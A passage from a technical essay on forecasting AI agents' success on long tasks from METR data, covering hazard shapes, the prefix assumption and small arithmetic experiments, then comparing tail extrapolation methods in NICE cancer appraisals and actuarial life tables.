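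With constant hazards, k is 1 and the factor is 2. The chance that two attempts at two-hour tasks both succeed is then the same as the chance that one attempt at a four-hour task succeeds, because either way the agent is exposed to the same risk for four hours. The equivalent single task takes 2 hours 50 minutes if k is 2 and eight hours if k is 0.5. On a chart where each step along the horizontal axis doubles the task length, the curve for two successes is the ordinary success curve shifted by 1/k steps.

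The differences to measure are small. For a log-logistic curve with β at 0.8, two runs of the same task at the 50% horizon both succeed 33% of the time if k is 0.8, 36% if k is 1 and 43% if k is 2. The maximum is 50%, reached if the agent always succeeds on some tasks and never on the others.

GPT-5 always succeeded on one third of the tasks near its horizon and had mixed results on another third. If it succeeded half the time on each task in the mixed third, two runs would both succeed on about 42% of all these tasks (1/3 + 1/3 × 1/4). With Zhao's estimated slope of 1.11 for GPT-5 on METR's first suite, that gives a k of roughly 2.3. Zhao's estimate from the full set of runs is 3.7, with a 95% interval from about 2.1 to 8.5.

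Zhao reanalysed both METR public data releases in this way, covering 33 models from the first suite and 20 from the current one. In more than 600 combinations of model and analysis method, no interval showed k below 1. These combinations overlap heavily, and Zhao describes the result as a failure to find falling hazards, not as evidence against them.

Many of the intervals for the strongest models (those with horizons of at least 100 minutes) lie entirely above k = 1, which would mean rising hazards. The number depends on which data the analysis includes.

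| Data included | First suite: models with k above 1 | Current suite: models with k above 1 |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs of runs | 5 of 5 | 9 of 10 |
| Only pairs of runs from different batches | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Only tasks with measured human times | 3 of 5 | 0 of 10 |

Using only runs from different batches guards against runs that fail together for reasons unrelated to the task. If METR launches several runs at once and a server fails, the shared failures make the task look harder than it is and raise the estimate of k. Zhao found no clear sign of this, but the check would usually miss a modest correlation. For the strongest models on the first suite, it could not rule out a correlation large enough to bring k down to 1. Results from separate batches are therefore better evidence, although only five of the ten models in the current suite have enough of them.

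The last row is harder to explain. Dropping tasks whose length an expert estimated removes many of the longest tasks, which widens the intervals, but it also changes the estimates. Across all the models Zhao could analyse in the current suite, the median k was about 1.5 with all tasks, 1.3 with measured tasks only, and almost exactly 1 with estimated tasks only. Since the combined figure is higher than either separate figure, mixing the two kinds of task may itself have raised it, though the figure for estimated tasks covers fewer models. Zhao did not identify the cause.

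Errors in the human times probably make a rising hazard harder to detect. When Zhao corrected for them with the simulation method METR had used, the typical k for the strongest models in the current suite rose from 1.9 to 2.3. However, this correction assumes that the recorded times scatter around the true times, and it would be too large if the reverse were true.

The success curves themselves provide some evidence for k above 1. On the first suite, the estimated slope β was above 1 for 15 of 32 models, including GPT-5 and o3. Since k cannot be smaller than β, if these estimates are right, they imply rising hazards for those models even without data from repeated runs. On the current suite, only one of 20 models had an estimated slope above 1.

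Zhao describes two other analyses of METR's repeated runs that also put k above 1. Alfredo Merlet Echavarría calculated the task length at which four runs all succeed half of the time, and found it about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary 50% horizon. With constant hazards it would be four times shorter, so in Zhao's model the result implies k of about 1.6. *The declining hazard reported for AI agents is a pooling artefact*, an anonymous submission to the 2027 ICLR machine-learning conference, estimated the distribution of task frailty without assuming a formula for it, and its corrected values of k were above 1. All three analyses use the same runs, so their agreement helps confirm the calculations more than it provides independent evidence about agents.

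I think these results together are enough to reject the claim that METR's data show agents becoming less likely to fail as they work. They are much weaker evidence for the opposite claim, because every estimate of k above depends on an assumption about what makes long tasks hard.

### The prefix assumption

To interpret k as the shape of an agent's hazard within a task, we have to assume that the beginning of a long task is as hard as a short task. Zhao calls this the prefix assumption. It implies that an agent that completes 90% of one-hour tasks also has a 90% chance of getting through the first hour of a ten-hour task.

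There are good reasons to doubt that an agent is as likely to fail in the first hour of a long task as in a one-hour task. A ten-hour programming task may start with a large unfamiliar codebase, while a one-hour task may involve a single file, so the agent on the longer task has more to read and more ways to misunderstand it from the start. Another long task might instead start with an easy hour of setup.

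Such a difference usually cannot be seen in METR's pass/fail results. Suppose an agent completes 90% of one-hour tasks and 60% of ten-hour tasks. It might get through the first hour of a ten-hour task 90% of the time and then finish two thirds of the runs that get that far. Or it might get through the first hour only 70% of the time, because the project is larger, and then finish 86% of the runs that get that far. Both give 60% success, so a scorer that checks only the finished work records the same results.

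Zhao's proof generalises this example. If success falls as tasks get longer, we can draw one survival curve through the success rates and imagine an agent for which each short task is the beginning of a longer one. This agent would produce the same results as the real one, however the real one behaves in the first hour. Some data, such as a higher success rate on longer tasks, would rule out the assumption that short tasks are the beginnings of longer ones, but the usual pattern of falling success does not.

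An estimate of k can then combine two effects. The accumulated risk within a run may grow as a power of the agent's progress, and longer tasks may be harder from the start, by some power of their total length. When both hold, the exponents add, as the ICLR submission also found. A measured k of 2 could therefore mean a rising hazard within tasks that are equally hard at the start, a constant hazard (an exponent of 1) within tasks whose hourly risk is proportional to their length, or a falling hazard with an even stronger effect of length.

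If the hazard rises as an agent works, a developer could help by restarting it regularly from a checked intermediate result. If long projects are harder throughout, restarting would help much less, and the developer would need to make each part of the project smaller or easier to understand.

### The same steps inside a longer task

Testing the prefix assumption requires tasks with identical beginnings and a record of whether the agent is still on track at some fixed point. Zhao built such a test from a step-by-step calculation. The prompt gives a language model a starting number and two lists, a and b. At each step, the model multiplies the current number by the next entry in list a and adds the next entry in list b. If the current number is 3 and the next entries are 2 and −1, the new number is 5.

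Each 24-step problem was the first 24 steps of a 48-step problem. If the prefix assumption holds, a model should do equally well on those 24 steps in both versions. Zhao generated 100 problems for a pilot and ran Qwen3-8B, a small open model that reasons before it answers, eight times on each version.

The model got the same first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs (87%) when the task ended there, and in 573 of 800 (72%) when it continued to step 48. Its success rate on those steps was lower in the longer version for 65 of the 100 problems, higher for 17 and the same for 18. On two further sets of 100 problems, success fell by 9.5 to 14 percentage points, depending on the problems and on how randomly the model chose its words.

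A larger model from a different developer, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, made too few mistakes on 24 steps, so Zhao compared 48 steps with 96. Its success rate on the first 48 steps was 31.5 points lower in the 96-step version. The model gave no readable answer in 69 of its 800 long runs, and counting those as failures explains part of the drop. Even if all 69 had the first 48 steps right, the drop would be at least 22.8 points.

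Much of the effect came from the length of the lists in the prompt. To separate this from the number of steps, Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the longer lists but asked for only the first 24 results. The longer lists lowered success by 11.5 points, although they added just 144 tokens (short pieces of text). Asking for more steps with the lists unchanged made little difference. For gpt-oss-20b, the longer lists accounted for about half the total drop, and asking for more steps also had a clear effect.

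The first 24 steps do not use the extra list entries. The model may have more trouble finding the right entry in a longer list, or it may make mistakes because it writes a longer chain of reasoning. The experiment does not separate these explanations, but under either one, the size of the whole task made the early steps harder, which violates the prefix assumption.

The experiment also gives direct evidence that, on at least some problems, the models accumulated risk faster in the second half of a run. If the average hazard does not rise, a model's chance of getting every step right must be at least the square of its chance of getting the first half right. Success was 50 to 63 percentage points below that minimum for Qwen3-8B on the 48-step problems, and 13 points below it for gpt-oss-20b on 96 steps. Both comparisons use two points in the same runs, so they do not need the prefix assumption.

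When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the correct value after step 24 and set the remaining steps as a new problem, its error rate returned to that of an ordinary 24-step problem. The restart had the hoped-for effect, but it required someone to supply the correct value, and the new problem also had shorter lists.

Using only the final results of these runs made the hazard look too steep. In one comparison, Zhao applied the method from the ICLR submission and got a k of 7.5 from final results at different lengths, but 4.2 from progress within the 48-step runs. If METR's longer tasks are also harder from the start, the estimates of k above 1 from its data are probably too high for the same reason.

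These experiments don't show how large any error would be on METR's tasks. They used two small models and one kind of arithmetic, and the models had no tools, feedback or chance to test their work. A single wrong step counted as a failure, whereas a software agent can run its program, see an error message and fix the fault. Nobody knows, either, how doubling the number of steps from 24 to 48 compares with doubling the time a task takes a human. The result shows that the prefix assumption can fail badly in a case where the early steps are identical, but we don't yet know whether it fails for realistic agent tasks, or in which direction.

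To check this on realistic tasks, a tester could write a short and a long version of the same project with an identical first part, run the agent several times on each, and record whether that first part is correct. The hard part would be finding work that divides naturally at a fixed point, since agents may order the work differently when they know more is coming.

### What happens from one step to the next

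Two earlier studies of step-by-step work help explain why the risk might rise. Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary that paired common words with numbers. On each turn, the model received a word and had to look up its number and add it to a running total. Because the prompt supplied the plan and the knowledge needed, any failure was in carrying out the instructions.

Nearly all of the models got the first step right almost every time. But when it had to answer without reasoning first, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made at least one mistake in more than half of its runs by the fifteenth turn. A model with a constant 99% accuracy per step would take 69 steps to fail that often. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the conversation went on.

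To find out why accuracy dropped in longer conversations, Sinha and colleagues edited the record of earlier turns. Even with a completely correct record, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone reduced it. Inserting mistakes into the record lowered accuracy further, even in larger models, apparently because the models continued the pattern of errors in their own previous answers.

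A hazard is the risk of the first failure, so only the decline in performance that occurs even when every earlier step was correct makes it rise. The effect of earlier mistakes starts after the first one and would reduce an agent's chance of recovering, which matters on tasks where mistakes can be repaired.

Reasoning before each answer removed models' sensitivity to their earlier mistakes and let them carry out many more steps in a single turn (more than 2,100 for GPT-5). Current agents generally reason, so results for models that answer immediately may be a poor guide to how they fail. But reasoning does not guarantee a constant hazard, because both models in Zhao's experiments reasoned and still accumulated risk faster in the second half.

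Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, tried to derive the success curve from the way language models process text. A model repeatedly works out which earlier tokens matter for the next one, a process called attention. In their theory, small errors in attention add up over the length of the task, and the model produces a wrong token when the total passes a threshold. The resulting accuracy on a task of length c is

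a(c) = γ(q/2, q/(2rc²))/Γ(q/2),

where γ(x, y) is the integral of u^(x−1)e^(−u) from zero to y, and Γ(x) is the same integral from zero to infinity. The parameter r measures the noise per token, and q is roughly the number of different ways in which the model can go wrong. If q is 2, the formula simplifies to 1 − exp(−1/(rc²)).

They tested it with about 200,000 prompts on eight tasks, including arithmetic, reversing a list and the calculation that Zhao later used. The models were Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1, all with reasoning switched on. A constant, independent error rate per token did not fit the results well. The new formula usually fit well, although it showed systematic errors in some cases and failed completely on one task.

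This curve is unusual because accuracy stays close to 100% for short tasks, then drops, and finally falls only as a power of task length. The hazard rises at first and falls later. With q at 2, the 99% horizon is 39% of the 50% horizon, compared with 1/69 for the exponential. On tasks 40 times longer than the 50% horizon, accuracy is still about 1 in 2,300, whereas the exponential gives less than one in a trillion. A theory in which errors accumulate can therefore produce both high reliability on short tasks and a long tail like the log-logistic's.

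The long tail comes from differences between inputs. In the theory, the errors on some inputs happen to be small, and the model still succeeds on those inputs when tasks are very long. The same sorting produced the falling hazard in the table of routine and fiddly tasks, though here all the inputs belong to a single type of problem.

The theory also gives a reason to expect the prefix assumption to fail. Errors accumulate over everything in the model's context, so a longer input could disturb even the early steps, as the longer lists did in Zhao's experiments. But the fits do not establish the mechanism. Raju and Netrapalli assumed that errors from different tokens tend to push in the same direction. Even with clean data and hundreds of runs at each length, the assumption that these errors are unrelated fitted about equally well, though it gave larger values of q that were harder to interpret.

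These experiments also help explain why METR's success curves are so flat. With q at 2, the 80% horizon is about two thirds of the 50% horizon, but for METR's agents it is usually between a sixth and a quarter. Success falls sharply with task length when the tasks are all of one kind, but much more gradually in a suite that mixes programming, cybersecurity and machine learning. A major reason is probably that tasks that take humans the same time vary widely in difficulty, as Jonas Moss also found.

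### How many long tasks are easy

A forecast of success on month-long tasks depends both on how an agent behaves within a single task and on how many of those tasks are unusually easy for their length. In the example of routine and fiddly tasks, almost all the successes beyond 8 hours come from the routine half. If a few tasks were even easier than the routine ones, they would account for nearly all the successes at long enough task lengths.

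The Weibull and log-logistic curves differ greatly in this respect. For the earlier agent with a 4-hour horizon, the two curves agree closely between 36 minutes and 4 hours. If every task has a constant hazard, Zhao's results give the distribution of hazards that each curve requires. The log-logistic requires about 5% of tasks to have a hazard so low that the agent would have at least an even chance of completing 160 hours of such work. The Weibull requires fewer than one task in a trillion to have a hazard that low.

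Neither figure follows from a theory of how agents fail. The log-logistic's 5% might be reasonable if many long projects consist of familiar work with frequent checks. The Weibull's figure looks too low to take literally, since a large collection of real tasks probably includes some long but straightforward ones, even if METR's suite has few.

Month-long test tasks could show which curve is closer to the truth. On 60 different 160-hour tasks, the 4-hour agent would succeed about four times under the log-logistic and probably not at all under the Weibull. To separate the curves as clearly for an agent with a 40-hour horizon, the tasks would have to be about 1,600 hours long, which is most of a working year.

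## How medicine chooses a curve for survival beyond the trial

When a company asks the health service in England to pay for a new cancer drug, many of the patients in its trial are often still alive. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the service on what to fund, weighs the drug's cost against the extra life it gives, and much of that extra life comes after the trial ends. *Prevalence of Immature Survival Data for Anti-Cancer Drugs* (Gibbons and Latimer, 2024) reports that 41% of NICE's decisions in single-drug cancer appraisals between 2015 and 2017 relied on immature survival data. Health economists therefore have to choose a survival curve for years they have not observed, and they have written detailed advice on how to do it.

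The total benefit to patients depends on mean survival, which is the area under the whole survival curve. A few patients who live for decades can contribute a large part of that area, so NICE cannot avoid extrapolating by using median survival, even when a trial lasts long enough to show it.

The curves for the 4-hour agent show how large this effect can be if we change the hours to years. Suppose 80% of patients live at least seven months and half live at least four years. The Weibull, log-normal and log-logistic curves can all pass through both points and nearly agree between those points. But mean survival is 11 years on the Weibull curve, about 50 years on the log-normal and infinite on the log-logistic. The log-logistic mean is infinite because, when β is 1 or less, the curve falls too slowly for the area under it to be finite. If we count only the first 40 years, the mean is about 9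 years on the Weibull and just under 12 on the other two.

The tail matters much less for a 50% time horizon, which is a median, than for a forecast of success on month-long tasks.

### From a set of curves to a plausible tail

NICE's Decision Support Unit, a group of university researchers, has published three documents on choosing a curve for survival beyond the trial. The documents are guidance for companies and assessors, not formal NICE policy. Latimer (2011), in *Survival Analysis for Economic Evaluations Alongside Clinical Trials*, sets out the basic procedure. Rutherford, Lambert and colleagues (2020), in *Flexible Methods for Survival Analysis*, add more flexible curves and test them on simulated trials. The unit's download page for the 2020 document has carried an updated version since March 2022. The third document, from 2025, covers expert judgement.

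Latimer reviewed 45 NICE appraisals of cancer treatments and found that analysts often seemed to choose curves subjectively. Analysts had extrapolated with a formula in 32 of the appraisals, but had tried more than one formula in only 17, and often only two. Latimer therefore asks analysts to begin with a standard set: the exponential, Weibull, Gompertz, log-logistic, log-normal and generalised gamma. If none of these is suitable, they can join several curves or use a spline.

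Analysts next examine the hazard during the trial, for example by plotting log(−log S(t)) against log t. A Weibull curve gives a straight line with slope k on this plot, and an exponential gives one with slope 1. A clear bend suggests that no single Weibull will fit. If the hazard rises and then falls, the exponential, Weibull and Gompertz are all unsuitable, because their hazards cannot change direction.

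Analysts then compare the remaining curves with an information criterion. Akaike's criterion (AIC) is 2p − 2 log L, where p is the number of parameters and L is the likelihood. A lower score is better. The Bayesian criterion, which Hamilton used on METR's data, is similar but usually penalises extra parameters more heavily.

If nearly all the patients have died, these steps may be enough. If many are still alive, Latimer recommends comparing the extrapolated part of each curve with evidence from outside the trial, such as an older trial with longer follow-up or a registry of patients with the same disease. For example, if a registry shows that 10% of patients survive for five years, a curve that predicts 0% or 40% is probably wrong. The main weakness of this check is that registries rarely cover the new drug, so they help most with the control group. The analyst still has to assume how long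 the drug's effect lasts.

Rutherford and colleagues add a check that doesn't require a disease registry. National statistics give the death rate for people of each age and sex, and patients with a serious illness should almost never have a lower rate than their peers. Analysts can build this background death rate into the curve, or at least plot it beside the extrapolated hazard to see whether the hazard falls below it.

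Often more than one curve remains plausible, and Latimer then recommends calculating the drug's cost-effectiveness under each. *Cost-effectiveness of tremelimumab plus durvalumab versus sorafenib for unresectable hepatocellular carcinoma*, a study of two liver cancer treatments in China, does this. The study uses the log-logistic curve in its main analysis, then repeats the calculation with log-normal, Gompertz and generalised gamma curves, a spline, and a model in which some patients are cured. It also compares each curve with observed five-year survival and reports its prediction for ten-year survival.

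Testing rival assumptions sometimes shows that the choice between them does not change the decision. Latimer describes an appraisal of rituximab for lymphoma in which fewer than half the patients in the trial had died. The manufacturer's model implied that delaying the disease would also prolong life, so the assessors repeated the calculation assuming it would not. The drug still cost less than £20,000 per quality-adjusted life year gained, which made the committee more confident in recommending it.

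### Asking experts for a number

Companies usually consult clinicians about the tail by showing them the fitted curves and asking which look plausible. *Expert Elicitation for Long-Term Survival Outcomes* (Oakley, Ren and colleagues, 2025) considers this a poor use of experts. People who see a curve first tend to stay close to it, and their approval doesn't show how uncertain they are.

They recommend asking each expert for a probability distribution for S(T), the share of patients still alive at one chosen time T after the trial. T should be late enough for the fitted curves to differ, but not so late that nearly everyone will have died or that the experts have no relevant experience. The experts answer before they see any extrapolation.

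They also discuss what might raise or lower the hazard after the trial. Patients will get older and the treatment may wear off, but those who have survived so far may have been healthier to begin with. The person running the exercise can then check whether an expert's answers are consistent, for example by calculating the range of S(T) that would be likely if the hazard stayed constant from late in the trial onwards. An expert who thinks survival could well be above that range should also think the hazard could fall, and otherwise needs to change one of the two answers.

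The analyst uses these answers, along with the trial data, to eliminate any curve that fits the trial badly, has a hazard that moves in a direction the experts consider implausible, or gives a prediction for S(T) that barely overlaps with theirs. Oakley and colleagues want the analyst to report results for every remaining curve and to acknowledge that neither the data nor the experts' answers are enough to choose between them.

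They do not expect great precision, since experts may be able to say only whether survival will be nearer 10% or 1%. Companies used a structured method to obtain such distributions in only four of the 35 recent NICE cancer appraisals in the review.

### A good fit can have a bad tail

Rutherford and colleagues show why an information criterion alone is not enough to choose a curve. They simulated a trial with three years of follow-up, using patients whose true survival over 40 years was known. Most of the curves they fitted matched the three years well. The log-normal had the best AIC and the Weibull the worst.

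Over 40 years, the two curves with the best AIC made the worst predictions. The Weibull did best but was still far from the truth. All the fitted hazards were falling at three years and kept falling, eventually dropping below the death rate of healthy people the same age as the simulated patients. The true hazard began to rise after about 12 years because the survivors were getting old. Rutherford and colleagues conclude that an analyst should reject all of these curves as estimates of mean survival.

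The AIC failed here because it depends only on data from the observed period. Within that period, it gives most weight to the early months, when most deaths occur. The short tasks in METR's suite have a similar influence on METR's fits.

Adding background mortality to a spline brought its prediction close to the truth. Even when Rutherford and colleagues replaced the English death rates with those of Finnish women from nine years earlier, the spline only slightly underestimated survival and still did better than a spline with no outside information.

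Rutherford and colleagues repeated the comparison in 32 simulated settings, and no method was best in all of them. The log-logistic and log-normal often overestimated mean survival. The Weibull generally had the smallest errors among the standard curves, but the deaths were simulated from Weibull distributions, which may have favoured it.

Longer follow-up did not always help either. In one simulated trial, a spline without background mortality underestimated survival when fitted to three years of data. When fitted to five years, it overestimated survival and had a larger error in mean survival.

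### Early predictions against later follow-up

Researchers can run the same kind of test on real trials if they wait for later data. Bullement, Willis and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation of survival extrapolation in immuno-oncology using multiple pre-planned data cuts*, used a trial of avelumab, a drug that helps the immune system attack cancer. The 88 patients in the trial had metastatic Merkel cell carcinoma, a rare skin cancer. The investigators had planned four analyses, after every surviving patient had been in the trial for at least 12, 18, 24 and 36 months. Bullement and colleagues fitted curves to the data from each analysis and compared them with the data from the last, in which 32.1% of patients were alive at 36 months.

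They excluded the exponential, Weibull and Gompertz at the start because the hazard seemed to rise and then fall. The table shows predictions from three of the remaining curves. The spline is a log-logistic curve with one extra bend.

| Minimum follow-up when fitted | Log-normal | Log-logistic | Spline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 21.9% | 20.6% | 25.5% |
| 18 months | 23.4% | 22.3% | 27.0% |
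| 24 months | 26.1% | 24.7% | 30.1% |
| Observed survival at 36 months | 32.1% | 32.1% | 32.1% |

Every curve predicted too few survivors, although each had matched 12-month survival to within a percentage point. A group of patients was doing much better than the early deaths suggested, and the survival curve was levelling off. The log-logistic was 4.1 points too low at 36 months even when Bullement and colleagues fitted it to the final data, because a two-parameter curve could not fit both the early deaths and the later plateau.

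The log-normal had the best AIC in the 12-month data, but the spline's was only 1.6 higher. By a common rule of thumb, a gap of less than 2 is not a reason to reject the worse curve. An analyst who expected some patients to survive for a long time could therefore have chosen the spline at 12 months and reduced the error from 10.2 points to 6.6. That expectation had to come from knowledge of the treatment, because the log-normal still had the better AIC.

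These errors also affect estimates of the drug's value. The curves fitted at 12 months underestimated average survival within the first three years by roughly half a month to a month. Bullement and colleagues calculate that a one-month error would raise avelumab's estimated cost per quality-adjusted life year by about £1,000. The full effect would probably be larger, since their calculation leaves out survival after three years.

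A small trial of one drug cannot show which curves work best in general. *Comparing Survival Extrapolation within All-Cause and Relative Survival Frameworks* describes a broader test by Gray and colleagues. They took 45 groups of cancer patients whose later survival was already known, hid the data after survival had fallen to 50%, 35% or 20%, and predicted average survival over the first ten years. The spline with the best AIC came within one month of the truth for only about half the groups (23 of 45), but the standard curve with the best AIC did so for only nine. Using Swedish cancer records with up to 40 years of follow-up, the paper also found that splines were generally more accurate over ten years.

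The best-fitting curve can also change as a trial continues. In the avelumab trial, the spline had a better AIC than the log-normal only once the data covered 24 months. *Health Technology Reassessment* compares early and five-year results from a trial of two melanoma drugs, pembrolizumab and ipilimumab. For the time until the disease progressed on ipilimumab, the best fit changed from the log-logistic to the Gompertz, but for overall survival it remained the log-normal.

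The log-logistic predicted too many long-term survivors in most of the simulations and too few in the avelumab trial. The curve did not account for ageing among the simulated patients, or for the unusually good outcomes of some avelumab patients. Which curve predicted better depended on what happened to the survivors after the observed period, so medical experience provides no general reason to prefer the log-logistic or the Weibull for AI agents.

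### An appraisal where a registry decided

Outside data can change the choice of curve, as in NICE's appraisal of pemetrexed for mesothelioma, a cancer that usually affects the lining of the lungs. The manufacturer argued unsuccessfully that NICE should use median survival because estimating the mean required uncertain extrapolation.

The independent assessors looked at a large American cancer registry to decide how to extrapolate. A small proportion of patients in the registry survived for a long time, so the assessors rejected the exponential curve and used a Weibull. They warned that the registry patients might differ from those in the trial in ways that affected survival. This was the only one of the 45 appraisals Latimer reviewed in which anyone used outside data to choose between curves.

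Changing the curve can greatly alter the estimated benefit. In the earlier example with a median of four years, the exponential gives a mean survival of 5.8 years and the Weibull gives 11. In a real appraisal, the benefit is the difference between the treatment and control groups, so the effect of changing the curve depends on the fitted curves and on how the analyst models the control group.

### What carries over to time horizons

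METR and others have already done the statistical part of this procedure, but they mostly haven't included evidence from outside the test suite about the long-task tail or reported forecasts under every plausible curve.

Forecasters could already run a test like Gray and colleagues' on AI agents. They would fit each curve to tasks below some length, such as two hours, and compare its predictions with the agents' results on longer tasks. Barry's test for METR left out families of related tasks, which could be of any length, so it did not specifically test extrapolation to longer tasks. The agents of 2024 would suit this test because their success rates fall nearly to zero on the suite's longest tasks. The results would show which curve extrapolated best for those agents, but newer agents might differ from them, as avelumab differed from older treatments.

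Another medical method is to fit the tail separately. In an appraisal of a lung cancer drug, assessors from Liverpool found that none of the manufacturer's curves fitted the whole trial. They used the observed survival rates for the early period and fitted an exponential only to the later part, where the risk of death seemed constant. A similar fit for agents would use only the longer tasks, so failures on very short tasks could not affect the tail.

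Rutherford and colleagues divided a simulated three-year trial into three periods and fitted a Weibull distribution to each. The result matched the trial reasonably well but extrapolated badly, because few patients were left in the last period. METR's suite likewise has few long tasks, so a curve fitted to them alone would be very uncertain.

Doctors also follow each patient over time, whereas METR's hazard comes from comparing tasks of different lengths, so it may mostly reflect differences between tasks. A doctor who expects a treatment to wear off therefore has a better reason to predict a rising hazard than an engineer who has seen agents lose track late in a long run.

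Asking engineers about S(T) itself would therefore make more sense. In one NICE appraisal, the company asked clinicians how many of 100 patients would be alive after four years. The equivalent question is how many of 100 different month-long projects an agent would complete. For an agent with a 4-hour horizon, the Weibull and log-logistic curves differ so much on such projects that even a rough answer could favour one of them. For an agent with a 40-hour horizon, the question would have to be about projects that take most of a year to distinguish the curves as well, and engineers have seen agents attempt few of those.

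Background mortality, the risk of death that everyone faces, eventually rises with age. This limits how long any survival curve can stay above zero, which is why counting only the first 40 years was reasonable in the earlier example. No comparable fact requires an agent's failure rate to rise on very long tasks or to stay above some minimum, so a forecaster cannot reject the log-logistic's long tail for the reason a doctor would.

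A trial gains long-term data as time passes if the investigators keep in touch with the patients, whereas a benchmark gains long tasks only if someone writes them and measures or estimates how long they take people. Agents have an advantage over patients in that METR can test an old agent on new tasks for as long as the developer keeps it available. METR did this with Claude Opus 4.5 when it introduced the 1.1 suite, and the new tasks greatly narrowed the confidence interval. Repeating this with much longer tasks would show which earlier curve best predicted the results.

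### Whether human success rates can serve as outside data

People have attempted many of METR's tasks, but their success rates are a poor substitute for either national mortality data or a disease registry, and the requirements for replacing each are different.

The human hazard could serve the same purpose as national mortality only if no agent's hazard could fall below it. Hamilton's Weibull fit for people, who succeed on about half of 1.5-hour tasks, has a k of 0.37 and gives a hazard of 0.22 per hour at a task length of one hour. The 4-hour agent's log-logistic has a hazard of 0.19 per hour at the same length. The rule would therefore reject the agent's curve at a length where METR has plenty of tasks, only because the agent does better than people.

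This holds for any choice of curves. An agent with a 50% horizon above 1.5 hours succeeds more often than people on tasks as long as its horizon, so its hazard must be lower than theirs somewhere below that length. The best agents' horizons passed 1.5 hours in 2025, so people's results cannot set a minimum hazard for them.

A registry is useful because it follows patients for longer than the trial does, but the human results come from the same tasks as the agents' results and so stop at the same task length. They are also sparse among the longest tasks, where forecasters most need them.

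Extending the human Weibull curve, with a k of 0.37 and a median of 1.5 hours, implies that people would complete only about 2% of tasks that take a working month. This is implausible, because professionals regularly complete projects of that length. The Weibull may be the wrong curve for people, but the conditions of METR's tests probably explain much of the discrepancy. The people METR hired were new to each project, and the human success rates count those who stopped for unrelated reasons as failures, which is like recording everyone who drops out of a trial as dead.

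Records of ordinary paid work would be better outside data. A software contractor might know what share of its one-week, one-month and six-month projects it delivered, and which of them consisted mostly of familiar work. That would give some idea of how many long projects are easy for their length, which is where the Weibull and log-logistic differ most. The records would still describe what people find easy, so someone would have to run agents on a sample of the projects to learn whether agents find the same ones easy.

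## How actuaries and reliability engineers treat the tail

Health economists take the national death rates in their survival curves from life tables, which list the probability of dying within a year at each age. Actuaries use such tables to price pensions and life insurance. So few people live past 105 that the observed death rates beyond that age are mostly noise, but actuaries still have to choose how to end the table.

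### Closing a life table

The Gompertz curve described earlier dates from 1825. Its hazard at age x is

μ(x) = a e^(bx).

For adults b is near 0.1, so the risk doubles about every seven years. William Makeham later added a constant for deaths that depend little on age, such as those from accidents, which gives μ(x) = c + a e^(bx). At high ages the exponential term is so much larger than c that the two laws have nearly the same tail.

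Other curves level off, and one possible reason is the frailty effect described earlier, in which the frailest die first. Suppose each person's Gompertz hazard is multiplied by a frailty from a gamma distribution with mean 1 and variance v. At age x, the average frailty of the survivors is 1/(1 + vH(x)), where H(x) = (a/b)(e^(bx) − 1) is the total hazard that a person of average frailty has faced so far. The hazard for the whole population is then

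a e^(bx) / (1 + v(a/b)(e^(bx) − 1)),

which approaches b/v. With b at 0.1 and v at 0.14, it levels off at about 0.7, although each person's own risk goes on doubling every seven years. If v is zero, the formula is Gompertz's again.

Theories of ageing do not settle whether mortality keeps rising at the oldest ages or levels off. *A Tale of Two Pathways to Gompertz Mortality* (Li, Zhou and Zhu, 2026) compares reliability theory, which treats the body as a system of parts that fail, with models in which a store of vitality runs down. Both can produce Gompertz's law, and both can be extended to produce a plateau.

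In practice, statisticians choose an ending by convention. The Human Mortality Database, a research collection of national death rates, fits the Kannisto curve to each calendar year's deaths from age 80 upwards:

μ(x) = a e^(b(x−80)) / (1 + a e^(b(x−80))).

This hazard levels off at 1 per year, which means a 63% chance of dying within a year. The fitted rates replace the observed ones starting at the first age from 80 onward at which 100 or fewer men, or 100 or fewer women, died, or at 95 if no earlier age qualifies. Everyone aged 110 or over goes into a single last row.

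How a mortality table ends can depend on its purpose, as two American insurance tables show. The American Academy of Actuaries and Society of Actuaries' *Report on the 2017 CSO and 2017 CSO Preferred Structure Table Development* (2015) describes a 2015 table of expected death rates that level off at 50% a year, with no final age. The 2017 table, which sets minimum reserves for insurers, starts from the same rates but needs a final age, so the actuaries raised the probability of death to 100% at age 120. This makes almost no financial difference to insurers, because at 50% a year only one 110-year-old in 1,024 reaches 120. The actuaries also added a margin to the 2017 rates (about 17% at age 80), large enough to cover the experience of 36 of the 51 companies that supplied data. They publish the margin separately, so readers can see how much it adds to the expected rates.

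In *The Force of Mortality at Ages 80 to 120*, Thatcher, Kannisto and Vaupel (1998) fitted six mortality curves to the generation born in 1871–80 and used each curve to calculate the highest age that anyone in it should reach. For men, that age ranged from 109.9 years with the Gompertz curve to 113.7 with the Kannisto, and for women from 111.9 with the Gompertz to 116.4 with the logistic.

Thatcher and colleagues also extrapolated the three best-fitting curves to age 120, using four age ranges and four sets of data, and published all 48 estimates of the hazard there. They set aside 15 as doubtful, and the rest lay between about 0.7 and 1.0. The worst of the 15, 0.24 for men, came from a curve fitted only to ages 99 and over, where suspiciously many people had a recorded age close to 100. Those few ages carried so much weight in the fit that they distorted the whole tail.

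### Does the risk of death level off after 105?

Demographers have argued for decades over whether death rates really level off at extreme ages or only appear to because of bad records. Barbi, Lagona and colleagues (2018), in *The Plateau of Human Mortality*, followed 3,836 Italians aged 105 or over between 2009 and 2015, of whom 953 were still alive at the end. They fitted a Gompertz hazard to the ages after 105 and tested whether its slope b was zero. They estimated b at 0.013 (standard error 0.017), compared with 0.103 for Italian women aged 65 to 80. A constant hazard of 0.645, equivalent to a 47.5% chance of dying each year, fitted about equally well.

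That is strong evidence against the mid-life slope continuing, but weaker evidence for a flat line. The 95% interval for b reaches about 0.046, and at that value the risk would still double every 15 years. Also, 90% of the observed years of life came before age 108, so there is little data on later ages.

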